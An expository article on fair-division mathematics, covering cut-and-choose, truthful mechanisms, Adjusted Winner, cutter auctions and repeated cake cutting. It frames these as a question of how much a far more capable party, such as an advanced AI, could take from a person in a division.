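# Can a fair-division procedure protect a person from a party that far outthinks them?

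## Fair division, honest reports and unequal minds

Fair division, a field shared by economics, mathematics and computer science, studies how to split something among parties who value its parts differently, so that each can accept the result as fair. In its best-known procedure, "I cut, you choose", one person cuts a cake in two and the other picks a piece. The idea is at least as old as the Book of Genesis, where Abraham proposes a division of the land of Canaan and lets Lot take his pick. The mathematics dates from the 1940s, when the Polish mathematicians Banach, Knaster and Steinhaus took up the problem of sharing a cake among several people (Endriss, *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, 2010).

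The procedure is appealing partly because neither person has to trust the other. A cutter who makes two equal halves cannot do badly, and the chooser takes the better piece. But a side that can predict the other's choice may cut, or report its tastes, with that prediction in mind, and get much more than half by its own valuation. How much more it can get, and whether a better procedure could prevent this, matters most when the gap in ability is wide. The gap would be especially wide between a person and an AI system far more capable than any person.

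### The cake model

Mathematicians draw the cake as the interval from 0 to 1. It stands for any divisible resource whose parts may be worth different amounts to different people. Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024), in *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting*, list land, time, memory in shared computing systems, clean water and greenhouse gas emissions among the examples. Each party $i$ has a density $v_i(x)$, which measures how much it values the cake around the point $x$. The value of a piece $P$ to that party is the area under the density over the piece:

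$$V_i(P) = \int_P v_i(x)\,dx$$

By convention the whole cake is worth 1 to everyone. This list of what each part is worth to a party is its valuation.

Much depends on two assumptions. The first is that values add up, so two separate pieces together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. The second is that no single point has any value, so every party has a midpoint where one cut makes two pieces it values equally. Goods that come in lumps break the second assumption. *Two person fair division*, a teaching page, gives the example of five marbles, where the most even split is two and three, and the chooser gets the three.

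A division among n parties is proportional if each gets at least 1/n of the whole by its own valuation. It is envy-free if no party prefers another's piece to its own. With three parties, a division can be proportional but not envy-free, since a party may value its own piece at a third of the whole and another's at a half. With two parties and nothing thrown away, the two conditions are equivalent, because a party that values its own piece at half or more must value the other piece at half or less.

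Economists also test whether a division is wasteful. A division is Pareto efficient if no other division would make one party better off without making another worse off. This test is weak on its own because, as Endriss points out, giving everything to one person usually passes it.

### Cut-and-choose, step by step

Under the rule, the cutter divides the cake into two pieces. The chooser then takes whichever piece it likes, and the cutter keeps the other.

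The cutter's safe strategy is to cut at its own midpoint, so that each piece is worth 0.5 to it. It then gets 0.5 whichever piece the chooser takes. The chooser's safe strategy is to take the piece it values more. The two pieces are worth 1 in total to the chooser, so they cannot both be worth less than 0.5, and it gets at least half wherever the cut falls. Half is therefore each side's guaranteed share, meaning the least it can get if it plays safe, whatever the other side does.

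Neither argument depends on how clever the other party is. Someone who can tell which of two pieces she prefers can secure at least half the value, by her own judgment, against any opponent.

Endriss puts the advice to cut evenly and to pick the better piece in parentheses because, strictly speaking, it isn't part of the procedure. The rule fixes who moves when, but the cutter chooses where to cut. A cutter with good information may have reasons to cut somewhere other than its midpoint.

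Even when both people play safe, the cutter gets exactly half and the chooser usually gets more. *Two person fair division* therefore strongly favors choosing over cutting, but notes that the advantage passes to the cutter once the cutter knows the chooser's preferences.

In a small example, a stronger party S and a weaker party H divide a cake whose left half is chocolate and right half is vanilla. S can predict H's valuation and compute its own best reply, but H cannot do the same to S. H values the chocolate at 0.7 and the vanilla at 0.3, while S values the chocolate at 0.3 and the vanilla at 0.7. For both parties, value is spread evenly within each flavour.

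H's density is therefore 1.4 on the chocolate and 0.6 on the vanilla, and H reaches a value of 0.5 at 0.5/1.4, or 0.357. S gets 0.3 from the chocolate half and needs another 0.2 from the vanilla, at 1.4 per unit of length. That takes a further 0.143, which puts S's midpoint at 0.643.

Suppose S cuts honestly, at 0.643. The left piece holds all the chocolate, worth 0.7 to H, plus a strip of vanilla worth 0.086 to H. H takes that piece, worth 0.786 in total to H, and S keeps the right piece, worth 0.5 to S. If H cuts honestly instead, H gets 0.5 and S gets 0.786.

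| Cut at | H takes the left piece, worth | S takes the right piece, worth | Total | Surplus over 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.357 (H cuts honestly) | 0.500 | 0.786 | 1.286 | 0.286 |
| 0.500 (one flavour each) | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.643 (S cuts honestly) | 0.786 | 0.500 | 1.286 | 0.286 |

The last column shows the surplus, which is the total value of the two parties' pieces, each valued by the party that receives it, minus their guaranteed shares. There is a surplus because their tastes differ. The highest possible total for this cake is 1.4, reached by giving each flavour to the party that values it more. All three divisions are still Pareto efficient. In each one, either H has no vanilla or S has no chocolate, so no swap would be acceptable to both.

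If S cuts honestly, H gets the whole surplus. S, the stronger party, gains less only because it does not use what it knows about H.

### Fair on the reports, or safe to be honest

In cut-and-choose the parties make moves, but under many other rules each party reports its valuation and the rule computes a division from the reports. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018) contains the textbook version, in which a procedure maps a cake-cutting problem to an allocation and every agent reveals its true valuation. Moves and reports can be hard to tell apart. A two-agent procedure in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (2026) has both parties mark their halfway points and then cuts at the rightmost mark. On the cake above, honest marks at 0.357 and 0.643 put the cut at 0.643, where S would have cut by itself. S's mark is a report about its valuation, but S can place it anywhere.

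Hence the interest in rules that make lying pointless. A rule is strategyproof, or truthful, if no party can ever gain by misreporting its valuation, whatever the others report. In symbols, let $M_i(f_1,\dots,f_n)$ be the piece that party $i$ gets when the reported densities are $f_1$ to $f_n$. If $f_i$ is the true density of party $i$, then for every false report $f_i'$ and all reports by the others,

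$$V_i(M_i(f_1,\dots,f_i,\dots,f_n)) \ge V_i(M_i(f_1,\dots,f_i',\dots,f_n))$$

*On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (Bu, Song and Tao, 2021) defines fairness and truthfulness using different valuations. A rule counts as proportional or envy-free if its allocations meet that standard under the valuations participants report. Truthfulness depends on whether a participant who lies gains according to their true valuation.

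A proportional rule guarantees H at least half by its reported valuation. If H reports honestly, it therefore gets at least half by its true valuation, whatever S reports. S's lies can only reduce what H gets above that half.

A truthful rule need not guarantee anyone a share. A rule that ignores every report and gives the whole cake to S is truthful, because no report changes the outcome. H would like a rule that is both truthful and proportional. H could then report honestly without considering S, and S's superior model of H would not help S choose what to report. Bu and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule is both truthful and proportional for general valuations.

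A rule may require the parties to report their complete valuations at once, or to answer a series of questions, such as what a given slice is worth or where a slice of a given worth would end. Bu and colleagues note that asking questions in sequence gives the parties much more room to manipulate. A party can fit each answer to what it has seen so far.

### What it means to outthink someone

For a division procedure, "far outthinks" refers to three abilities, and a party may have one without the others.

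One is predicting the other side's valuation. *Information Theoretic cutting of a cake* (2012) observes that most of the theory assumes the parties know either nothing or everything about each other's valuations. The paper instead treats knowledge as a quantity and looks for each party's gain as a function of how much information passes between them. Its everyday example is a shop, where the seller in effect cuts by setting a price and the buyer chooses between the item and his money. Most sellers know something about what buyers will pay, but none knows it exactly. S's advantage over H is likewise a matter of degree.

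A party must also compute the best misreport from that prediction. This takes little more than arithmetic when two parties divide a cake with one cut, but it can be very hard with more parties. Psomas (2026), in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, gives an envy-free protocol for any number n of agents. He designed it to be simple, yet its bound on the number of questions is $2^{O(n \log n)}$, which grows faster than exponentially in n. A person may know a friend's tastes perfectly and still not know how to use that knowledge to gain an advantage in such a protocol.

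Another ability is understanding the rule itself: what the safe strategy is, why it is safe, and whether the promised guarantee holds. Psomas gives reason to doubt that experts have this ability. In 2016 Aziz and Mackenzie published an envy-free protocol for any number of agents, which settled a famous problem. An earlier version of one of its subroutines contained an error, which others exposed with a five-agent counterexample. Psomas knows of no error in the revised version, but he claims that the solution "is not widely understood in the fair division community" and counts himself among those who do not understand it. If specialists cannot follow a guarantee, an ordinary participant has to take it on trust, perhaps from the party it is supposed to protect her against.

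AI systems already do this kind of mathematics. Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT-6 Astra generated the first versions of all the proofs in Psomas's paper, and he discarded several proofs and some faster protocols because they were too complicated. ChatGPT-6 Astra produced the results in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* on 30 and 31 October 2026. Proving theorems about a rule is a different task from exploiting a person under it, so neither paper is evidence of manipulation, but both suggest that a capable system would have little trouble with the rules themselves.

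### Why the question comes up for humans and AI

Several researchers now propose that people make deals with advanced AI systems. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems with human-level abilities and goals of their own should be able to hold property, make contracts and sue, because trade gives both sides something to lose from conflict. In one example, humans promise an AI some computing power for its own ends, and the AI hands over the cure for a deadly cancer. They stress that such contracts are positive-sum, since each side gives up something it values less than what it gets. The contracts therefore create a surplus, in the sense used above, that has to be divided somehow between the two sides.

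Strong strategic reasoning makes such a partner worth having, but it should also make H nervous. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a forum post about deals with systems whose goals differ from ours, lists it as a possible requirement for high-value deals and describes it as skill in choosing actions while accounting for what other agents do. The post's author is unsure how much there would be to share, and puts the chance of a large, clearly recognisable zone of agreement below 80%.

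Humans would also negotiate knowing little about the other party, while an AI system trained on an enormous amount of human writing probably starts with a better picture of us. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a news report on these proposals, returns several times to the worry that nobody knows what an AI system wants, or whether "wants" is the right word. It describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice attached. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads work on model welfare at Anthropic, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model valued the money, if at all.

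*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) provides some early evidence by having language models bargain as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. Within one family of models, the more capable model takes the larger share whether it is buying or selling, though patience matters more than capability. Between models from different developers, capability alone does not determine who wins. In free bargaining like this, a party can gain by holding out. Cut-and-choose ends after two moves and leaves nothing to hold out for, so part of the more capable party's advantage should disappear, though an advantage in prediction would remain.

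A cake is a simplified stand-in for all this. It fits the sharing of a fixed stock of computing time better than it fits a trade of computing power for a cure, and it presupposes that both sides abide by the result. Within those limits, the worry that S will outthink H breaks up into questions with quite different answers:

- Does H keep its guaranteed share, here 0.5, whatever S does?
- Who gets the surplus, which on this cake can be as much as 0.4?
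- Can H see what its best move is?

A rule may do well on one of these and badly on another. H can be guaranteed 0.5 while the entire surplus goes to S. H can also have a guarantee and fail to use it. Suppose the cut falls at 0.4 and H, without thinking about densities, takes the right piece because it is bigger. That piece is worth 0.44 to H, while the smaller one is worth 0.56.

The surplus adds H's valuation to S's as if they were on the same scale. Endriss warns that such comparisons may not be reasonable between people, and they are even harder to justify between a person and a machine. A figure of 0.786 means that a party got 78.6% of what the whole cake was worth to it. The model leaves out how much the cake mattered to that party.

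## What it is worth to know the other side's preferences in a single division

A cutter that knows the chooser's valuation can predict which piece the chooser will take from any cut, and so pick the cut that leaves the cutter the most. On the chocolate and vanilla cake, an honest cut by S gives S 0.5 and H 0.786. With a good model of H, S can get 0.786 and leave H 0.5.

### The best cut against a known chooser

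Let $m_H$ be H's midpoint, and suppose S makes a single cut at $x$. If $x$ lies to the right of $m_H$, the left piece is worth more than half to H, so H takes it and S keeps the right piece. If $x$ lies to the left of $m_H$, H takes the right piece. S's payoff is therefore

$$u_S(x)=\begin{cases}V_S([0,x]) & \text{if } x<m_H\\ V_S([x,1]) & \text{if } x>m_H\end{cases}$$

On either side, the piece S keeps grows as the cut moves towards $m_H$. S's best cut is right beside H's midpoint, and the most it can get is

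$$u_S^*=\max\{V_S([0,m_H]),\,V_S([m_H,1])\}$$

*Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (Brânzei and Phillips, 2026) calls this the cutter's Stackelberg value, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed firms entering a market. The definition assumes the chooser takes the piece it prefers and breaks ties in the cutter's favour, which leaves the chooser with exactly half.

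H's midpoint is 0.357. The piece to its left is worth 0.214 to S and the piece to its right 0.786, so S's Stackelberg value is 0.786. H values the two pieces equally, so S gets 0.786 from this cut only if H takes the left one. If S cuts at 0.36 instead, H prefers the left piece, worth 0.504 to H, and S keeps 0.784.

S gains 0.286 over an honest cut, which is the value S places on the strip between the two midpoints. If the midpoints coincided, there would be no strip, and S would gain nothing from a perfect model of H in a division with one cut.

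### What S cannot take

An honest H still gets at least half the total value, by its own valuation, under any rule that is proportional on the reports. Such a rule measures H's share by H's own report, and nothing S reports can change that. With n parties, H gets at least 1/n of the value.

The bound also limits what S can get. S can only take a piece that H values at half or less, so its best possible result is its favourite such piece. On this cake, S gives up the least value by leaving H chocolate. A half share for H then takes 0.357 of chocolate, worth 0.214 to S, so S can get at most 0.786. Cut-and-choose already lets S get this much. Other proportional rules may make the manipulation harder or easier, but none can give S more against an honest H.

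A rule could promise H more than half only by promising S less than half. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2020), in *Guarantees in Fair Division*, study the most that a party can secure under a rule, even if it knows nothing about the others and assumes the worst. They find that when values add up, 1/n is the best guarantee any rule can offer to everyone. With two parties, this is because S might have the same valuation as H. The two pieces would then be worth 1 in total to each of them, so the pieces could not both be worth more than half.

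Without additivity, even the utility a person can guarantee herself can depend on whether she cuts or chooses. In Bogomolnaia and Moulin's example, Ann and Bob must use up ten units of something, such as time spent on an activity. Ann's utility from $x$ units is $x(12-x)$, so she wants a moderate amount, while Bob's is $x(x-6)$, so he wants none or a lot. If Ann cuts, she can secure 35 by making two equal shares. If Bob cuts and offers her nothing or all ten units, she does best by taking all ten, which gives her 20.

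### Cutting or choosing

On the chocolate and vanilla cake, H gains nothing by swapping roles with S. An uninformed H plays safe and cuts at its own midpoint, 0.357, and S takes the right-hand piece and again gets 0.786. Brânzei and Phillips point out that, with a single cut, a party that chooses after the other has cut evenly always gets exactly its Stackelberg value. S does not need a model of H when it chooses, because H's cut reveals the midpoint.

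| Who cuts | What the cutter knows | Cut at | H gets | S gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | H's valuation | just right of 0.357 | 0.500 | 0.786 |
| S | nothing about H | 0.643 | 0.786 | 0.500 |
| H | nothing about S | 0.357 | 0.500 | 0.786 |
| H | S's valuation | just left of 0.643 | 0.786 | 0.500 |

The table shows that the advantage moves from the chooser to the cutter when the cutter knows the chooser's preferences. *Two person fair division* has another example, in which the cake is half chocolate and half white, the chooser is allergic to chocolate, and the cutter likes both flavours equally. The cutter offers two thirds of the white cake, the chooser accepts, and the cutter keeps two thirds of the whole cake. The chooser would have accepted just over half of the white cake, which would have left the cutter with almost three quarters of the whole.

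H's problem is that it lacks information, and even a little would help it a lot. If H knows only that S prefers vanilla, it can cut at 0.5, leave S the vanilla and get 0.7. But this cut gives up H's guarantee. If H is mistaken and S takes the chocolate, H gets only 0.3.

### More cuts, more for S

If S can make only one cut, it must leave H everything on one side of it. Brânzei and Phillips consider a cutter that values the ends of the cake and a chooser that values the centre. With one cut the cutter must give up an end, but with two it can offer the centre and keep both ends.

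Suppose H's value density is 1.6 on the middle half of a cake and 0.4 on the outer quarters, and S's is the reverse. Both midpoints are at 0.5, so with one cut S gets 0.5 even if it knows H's preferences perfectly. With two cuts, S can offer H a central slice of length 0.3125, which is worth 0.5 to H but only 0.125 to S. S then keeps 0.875, while H still gets 0.5.

S can gain even without strong preferences of its own. In one of Brânzei and Phillips's illustrations, the cutter values every part of the cake equally and still gets 5/8 of the cake with two cuts.

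With unlimited cuts, S can rank every part of the cake by the ratio of its own value to H's, give H the parts with the lowest ratio until H has half, and keep the rest. On the chocolate and vanilla cake, this gives S no more than one cut did, because the parts S would give H are already together at one end.

### Two rules that use reports

A natural compromise is to have both parties report their midpoints and to cut halfway between the two reports. The party whose midpoint is further left gets the left piece. Honest reports of 0.357 and 0.643 put the cut at 0.5, so H gets the chocolate and S the vanilla, and each values their own piece at 0.7.

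S can do better by reporting a midpoint just above H's. If S reports 0.36, the cut falls at 0.3586. S gets 0.785 and H gets 0.502. With this lie, S gains 0.085 and H loses 0.198, more than twice as much.

H could try the same trick by reporting a midpoint just below 0.643. If both do, with H reporting 0.64 and S reporting 0.36, the order of the midpoints flips. The cut still falls at 0.5, but now S gets the chocolate and H gets the vanilla, and each values its piece at only 0.3. H's guarantee doesn't prevent this because it holds only when H reports honestly.

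In Adjusted Winner, a procedure devised by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor, each party spreads 100 points over a list of goods, and each good goes to the party that put more points on it. If one party then has more points in total, it hands over goods or parts of goods until the totals are equal, starting with the good for which the ratio of the two parties' points is closest to 1.

Treat each flavour as a good. H puts 70 points on chocolate and 30 on vanilla, S does the opposite, and both end up with 70. Now suppose S reports 69 on chocolate and 31 on vanilla. H still wins the chocolate, by one point, and S still wins the vanilla. On paper H has 70 points and S only 31, so H must hand over a fraction $t$ of the chocolate:

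$$70(1-t)=31+69t$$

The solution is $t = 39/139$, or about 28%. H keeps 50.4 points. By its reported valuation, S also gets 50.4. By its true valuation, S gets 78.4, with 70 from the vanilla and 8.4 from its 28% of the chocolate.

| S reports (chocolate / vanilla) | H gets | S really gets |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 70 (honest) | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 50 / 50 | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| 60 / 40 | 53.8 | 76.9 |
| 69 / 31 | 50.4 | 78.4 |
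| 71 / 29 | 50.4 | 21.3 |

In the table, H never gets less than 50, as the bound requires, and S never gets more than 78.6. S can get 75 by pretending to be indifferent between the flavours, and to do this safely it needs to know only that H prefers chocolate. To gain the last few points, S needs an almost exact estimate of H's report. If it overshoots by a single point, it wins the wrong flavour and ends up with 21.3.

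### When S is unsure about H

Cut-and-choose has the same sudden drop in S's payoff. If S cuts close to 0.357 and H takes the piece S wanted, S gets 0.214 instead of the 0.786 it expected.

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2022), in *Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences*, work out how a cutter should play when it has only probabilities for the chooser's values. In their model the cutter sorts several goods into two piles and may split any good between them. Let $a$ be what the cutter's preferred pile is worth to it, $b$ what the other pile is worth, and $P$ the chance that the chooser takes the preferred pile. The cutter's expected payoff is

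$$(1-P)\,a+P\,b=\frac{a+b}{2}+\left(\frac12-P\right)(a-b)$$

The first term is the cutter's half share, and the second is its expected gain from speculating. A wrong guess reduces the cutter's share by $a-b$, so mistakes hurt more when the piles are more lopsided. The chooser still gets at least half in every case, but a cutter who speculates gets its half only on average.

If S cuts beside 0.357, it gets 0.786 when it guesses H's choice correctly and 0.571 less ($a-b$) when it guesses wrong. With a 10% chance of a wrong guess, S expects 0.729. Cutting at 0.5 instead guarantees S 0.7 as long as H prefers chocolate at all, so S should try the more precise cut only if it is at least 85% sure of its guess. Knowing which flavour H prefers therefore raises what S gets from 0.5 to 0.7, and knowing how strongly H prefers it adds at most another 0.086.

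S can also protect itself against misjudging H's midpoint while giving up little. If S cuts at 0.4, it still gets 0.76 as long as H's true midpoint is no higher than 0.4.

With several goods, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser find that the cutter can insure itself by splitting more of them. Suppose the chooser values each of two goods at either 0 or 1, with equal probability. If one good goes in each pile, there is a 25% chance that the chooser prefers the good in the cutter's favourite pile. If the cutter splits both goods evenly, they don't affect which pile the chooser prefers. A cutter who knows the chooser's values never needs to split more than one good. Under uncertainty, the best plan in one of their examples with six goods splits five, and $P$ is 0.078. A cutter who dislikes risk chooses piles with a smaller $P$, which falls from 0.299 to 0.042 in an example with four goods.

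Uncertainty also makes the cutter's best plan harder to find. In an example with three goods, the cutter values them at 11, 9 and 1, and is very unsure what the third is worth to the chooser. It can split the third good evenly, so that it relies only on its nearly safe guess about the other two, and expect about 11. Or it can put the whole third good in the chooser's pile, accept a 21% chance of guessing wrong, and expect about 12. Plans in between do worse than both, so a cutter who improves its plan in small steps may get stuck at 11. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser give algorithms that come close to the best plan for some common kinds of uncertainty, but suspect that finding the exact best plan is intractable. A party with more computing power therefore has an advantage here beyond its better model of H.

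Which role is better depends on the number of goods. Suppose both parties' values for each good are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A half share is then worth 0.25 per good on average. With two goods, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser calculate that the chooser expects 0.381 per good and the cutter 0.265. As the number of goods grows, the chooser's expected value per good falls toward 0.25 and the cutter's rises toward 0.375. In a simulation with normally distributed values, the cutter starts to do better than the chooser at about 15 goods.

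A cutter with 100 goods typically puts the 45 it likes best in one pile and the other 55 in a second. To a chooser whose tastes are unrelated to the cutter's, the 55 goods are nearly always worth more, so the chooser takes the smaller pile only 4% of the time. The cutter needs only a fair idea of how much people's values vary, not knowledge of this particular chooser.

With many goods, then, H has good reason to ask to be the cutter. Most people can rank a list by their own taste and offer the less attractive 55% of it. S's model of H doesn't help S as the chooser, because S can only take the pile it prefers.

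For the same random values and many goods, a cutter who knew all the chooser's values could rank the goods by the ratio of its own value to the chooser's and get 0.406 per good. The cutter could get four fifths of its gain over a half share without that knowledge.

Knowing the other side's preferences can be an advantage when two parties divide a single indivisible item. *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2024) discusses the "Texas Shootout", a clause that American business partners use to separate. One partner names a price, and the other must either buy the business or sell it at that price. A partner who names half of their own value for the business is guaranteed half of that value. Suppose the partner who names the price values the business at 1, while the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The safe price of 0.5 gives the first partner 0.5.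 Van Essen and Wooders's formula gives a best price of 0.375, which raises the first partner's average to 0.5625. If the first partner knew the other's value, they could name a price just over half of it, and the other would sell. The first partner would then get 0.75 on average, while the other's average would drop from 0.41 to 0.25, the minimum the procedure guarantees them on average.

An informed partner does at least remove some waste, because when neither partner knows the other's value, the business sometimes goes to the one who values it less. Van Essen and Wooders cite a 2018 analysis by Khoroshilov, which found the shootout fully efficient only if the partner naming the price is certain to know the other's value.

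### Auctioning the role of cutter

The economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Vincent Crawford described the informed cutter's advantage in 1972 and 1977, respectively. When both sides know each other's valuations, cut-and-choose selects the efficient, envy-free division that is best for the cutter. In *Efficient egalitarian equivalent allocations over a single good* (2008), LiCalzi and Nicolò expect the argument to shift to who gets to cut.

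Tossing a coin to decide who cuts does not help H. On the chocolate and vanilla cake, S gets 0.786 and H gets 0.5 whichever of them cuts. Even if both parties were equally informed, a coin toss would give each of them 0.786 or 0.5 with equal probability. That averages 0.643, less than the 0.7 both would get for certain if the cake were cut at 0.5. Nicolò and Yu (2006), in *Strategic Divide and Choose*, add that a coin toss can be inefficient if one party minds risk more than the other.

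Crawford's remedy, published in 1979, was to auction the right to propose a division. As LiCalzi and Nicolò describe it, the parties first agree on a bundle of goods to serve as currency, such as a proportional slice of everything. Each then bids a fraction of that bundle for the right. If the others accept the winner's proposal, it stands. If anyone refuses, everyone gets an equal share of each good, and the proposer must also give up the amount it bid from its own share.

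On the running cake, suppose the winning bid is $p$, measured as a fraction of the whole cake. A chooser who refuses gets 0.5 + $p$ of each flavour, so the proposer must offer at least that much. If S proposes, it pays H in chocolate and keeps $0.786-0.429p$. The two roles are equally good when

$$0.786-0.429p=0.5+p$$

which gives $p = 0.2$. H would face the same equation as proposer, because the two valuations mirror each other. Below 0.2 both would rather propose, and above it both would rather choose. At 0.2 H gets the chocolate, S gets the vanilla, and each has 0.7. Nobody has to report a valuation.

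Under Crawford's scheme, a proposer whose proposal was refused could owe payments they were unable to make. Demange's *Implementing Efficient Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations* (1984) kept the auction and extended cut-and-choose to more than two parties. According to LiCalzi and Nicolò, her version also removed the impossible payments.

Both versions assume that each party knows the others' preferences. H doesn't know S's, so it can't work out the right bid, which depends on S's valuation. If H bids 0.3 and wins, and S refuses its proposal, H is left with 0.2. H can always secure its guaranteed share of 0.5 by not bidding, but then S wins with a token bid and H gets barely more than 0.5.

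Van Essen and Wooders's remedy has the same weakness. In their version of the shootout, both partners name a price, a random draw then decides whose price counts, and the partner who named the higher price buys. The rule treats the partners identically, and it is still safe for a partner to name half of what the business is worth to them. But if S knows that H will do this, S can name a price just above H's to buy or just below it to sell. Either way, H gets about half of what the business is worth to H.

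Nicolò and Yu propose a step-by-step procedure in which two children, Hansel and Gretel, take turns proposing cuts. When neither accepts the other's cut, each child gets the part that it claimed and the other conceded, and they continue with what remains. It doesn't matter who starts, but each child must anticipate how the other will respond later to reach the intended result.

In *Fair Division with money and prices*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2022) also study bidding for the role of divider, but for indivisible goods with cash payments. They judge the rules by what a party can secure in the worst case, which is a more useful standard for someone in H's position.

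### Whether losing only surplus is unfair

One answer is that H has no complaint. It has half the cake by its own valuation and does not prefer S's piece. H would also have had 0.5 if the two had split each flavour in half, so S's gain leaves H no worse off than that split would. The surplus exists only because their tastes differ, and H had no prior claim to it.

The economist Randall Holcombe took the other view in 1997, arguing that an envy-free division can still be unfair. His example was cut-and-choose with an informed cutter. In *On the Fairness Literature*, Berliant, Dunz and Thomson replied that economists had known of this problem for decades and that it had motivated Crawford's auction. They did not dispute the asymmetry between cutter and chooser. A rule can produce envy-free divisions and still treat the parties differently, and they noted that cut-and-choose fails the test of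 anonymity, which requires a rule to ignore who is who.

Nicolò and Yu make the same complaint in terms of envy, writing that "the chooser envies the role of the divider". That description fits two people who know each other equally well. With one cut, however, H would get 0.5 in either role, so it has reason to envy S's knowledge rather than the divider's role. An anonymous rule does not remove this difference in knowledge, as the shootout with simultaneous prices shows.

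Berliant and colleagues also mention egalitarian equivalence, the standard that Crawford's auction meets. A division is egalitarian-equivalent if there is some reference bundle that every party values exactly as much as its own share. In this general form, the test is too weak to rule out S's advantage. When S cuts exactly at H's midpoint, S's own piece can serve as the reference, because H values both pieces at 0.5. The division fails only if the reference must be a proportional slice of the whole cake, since H's share is then equivalent to 50% of the cake and S's to 78.6%.

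The case against S is stronger under the midpoint rule and Adjusted Winner than under cut-and-choose. In cut-and-choose, an informed cutter keeps a surplus that the rule doesn't assign to either party. Under the other two rules, honest reports would give both parties 0.7, but S gains less than 0.09 by misreporting and reduces H to 0.5.

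## What a cutter can learn when the division is repeated

So far S has known H's valuation from the start. If the two divide the same kind of cake repeatedly, as colleagues do with shifts or computing time, S can start out knowing nothing about H. S learns from each choice H makes which side of the cut H's midpoint is on, and after a few choices S can get close to its Stackelberg value in every later round.

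The problem goes back to a small example in Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995). A cake has a cherry on it. The cutter doesn't care about the cherry and knows only the probability that the chooser likes it. The cutter can cut in one of two places, and the chooser picks left or right without seeing the cut. Aumann and Maschler asked which average payoffs the chooser could reach over many rounds. Brânzei and colleagues extended the problem to arbitrary valuations and cuts, and added the ordinary version, in which the chooser sees the cut before choosing.

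### Ten cuts to find a midpoint

Suppose H always takes the piece it prefers, which game theorists call myopic play. If H takes the left piece, H's midpoint is at the cut or to its left; otherwise it is at the cut or to its right. S can therefore search for the midpoint by repeatedly cutting in the middle of the range where it could still be, since each choice rules out half of that range.

In the strategy Brânzei and colleagues describe, S keeps track of the interval that must contain H's midpoint, starting with the whole cake. S cuts where the two parts of that interval are worth the same to S, watches what H takes, and discards the part that H's choice rules out. On the chocolate and vanilla cake, ten rounds go as follows.

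| Round | S cuts at | Left piece's worth to H | H takes | S gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.786 | left | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.583 | left | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.208 | 0.292 | right | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.438 | right | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.365 | 0.510 | left | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.339 | 0.474 | right | 0.203 |
| 7 | 0.352 | 0.492 | right | 0.211 |
| 8 | 0.358 | 0.501 | left | 0.785 |
| 9 | 0.355 | 0.497 | right | 0.213 |
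| 10 | 0.356 | 0.499 | right | 0.214 |

H's midpoint must now lie between 0.356 and 0.358, in a strip worth less than 1/1000 of the cake to S. Over the ten rounds of searching, S averaged 0.397, less than the 0.5 it would have got from honest cuts, and H averaged 0.569. But from round 11 S can cut at 0.358 every time and get 0.785, while H gets 0.501. S has made up its losses by round 14, and over 100 rounds it averages 0.746.

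Most of the later cuts were not worth making for a run of that length. If S had kept repeating its cut from round 2, it would have averaged 0.748 over the 100 rounds. A rough estimate of H's midpoint is easy to get and valuable, but further precision matters only when many rounds remain.

The general result uses regret, the total that S loses over $T$ rounds compared with getting its Stackelberg value $u_S^*$ every time:

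$$\text{Regret}_S=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(u_S^*-u_S^t\right)$$

A search of $\tau$ rounds loses S at most 1 per round. Afterwards S loses at most $2^{1-\tau}$ per round because it knows the midpoint only approximately, plus $\Delta/T$ for a small margin that makes sure H takes the intended piece. Here $\Delta$ is the highest density either party places on any part of the cake. The total is at most

$$\tau+T\left(2^{1-\tau}+\frac{\Delta}{T}\right)$$

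If S searches for $\log_2 T$ rounds, this comes to $\log_2 T+2+\Delta$, which is $O(\log T)$, meaning that it grows no faster than a constant times $\log T$. S makes about ten searching cuts in a thousand rounds and about twenty in a million, so S's average loss per round soon becomes negligible.

H keeps its guaranteed share throughout and loses only the surplus. S doesn't need much intelligence to take that surplus, since anyone could run this search by hand. If H were the cutter, H could run the same search on S, as long as S always took the piece it preferred. But S would see what H was doing and would have no reason to choose that way.

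### A chooser who sometimes takes the worse piece

H could also mislead S, and would lose very little by doing so when the cut is near H's midpoint. If S cuts at 0.36 and H takes the right piece instead of the left, H loses only 0.008, while S loses 0.568, about 70 times as much.

H can go further and act throughout the search as if its midpoint were 0.5, taking the right-hand piece whenever the cut is left of 0.5. S's ten cuts then close in on 0.5, and H collects 5.30 over those rounds instead of the 5.69 it would get by choosing honestly. But if S believes that H's midpoint is 0.5 and keeps cutting just to the right of it, H gets 0.7 in each later round instead of 0.501, and its total exceeds the honest total by round 12. *Non-Exploitable Protocols for Repeated Cake Cutting* (Tamuz, Vardi and Ziani, 2018) gives a two-day case in which the chooser knows how the cutter will react to its first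 choice. One lie on the first day raises the chooser's total from 1.1 to 1.5.

However, choosing honestly is not always a mistake. *Information Theoretic cutting of a cake* also considers repeated division, with a cutter who has only two possible cuts. According to Tamuz and colleagues, the paper finds an equilibrium in which the chooser takes the better piece each time.

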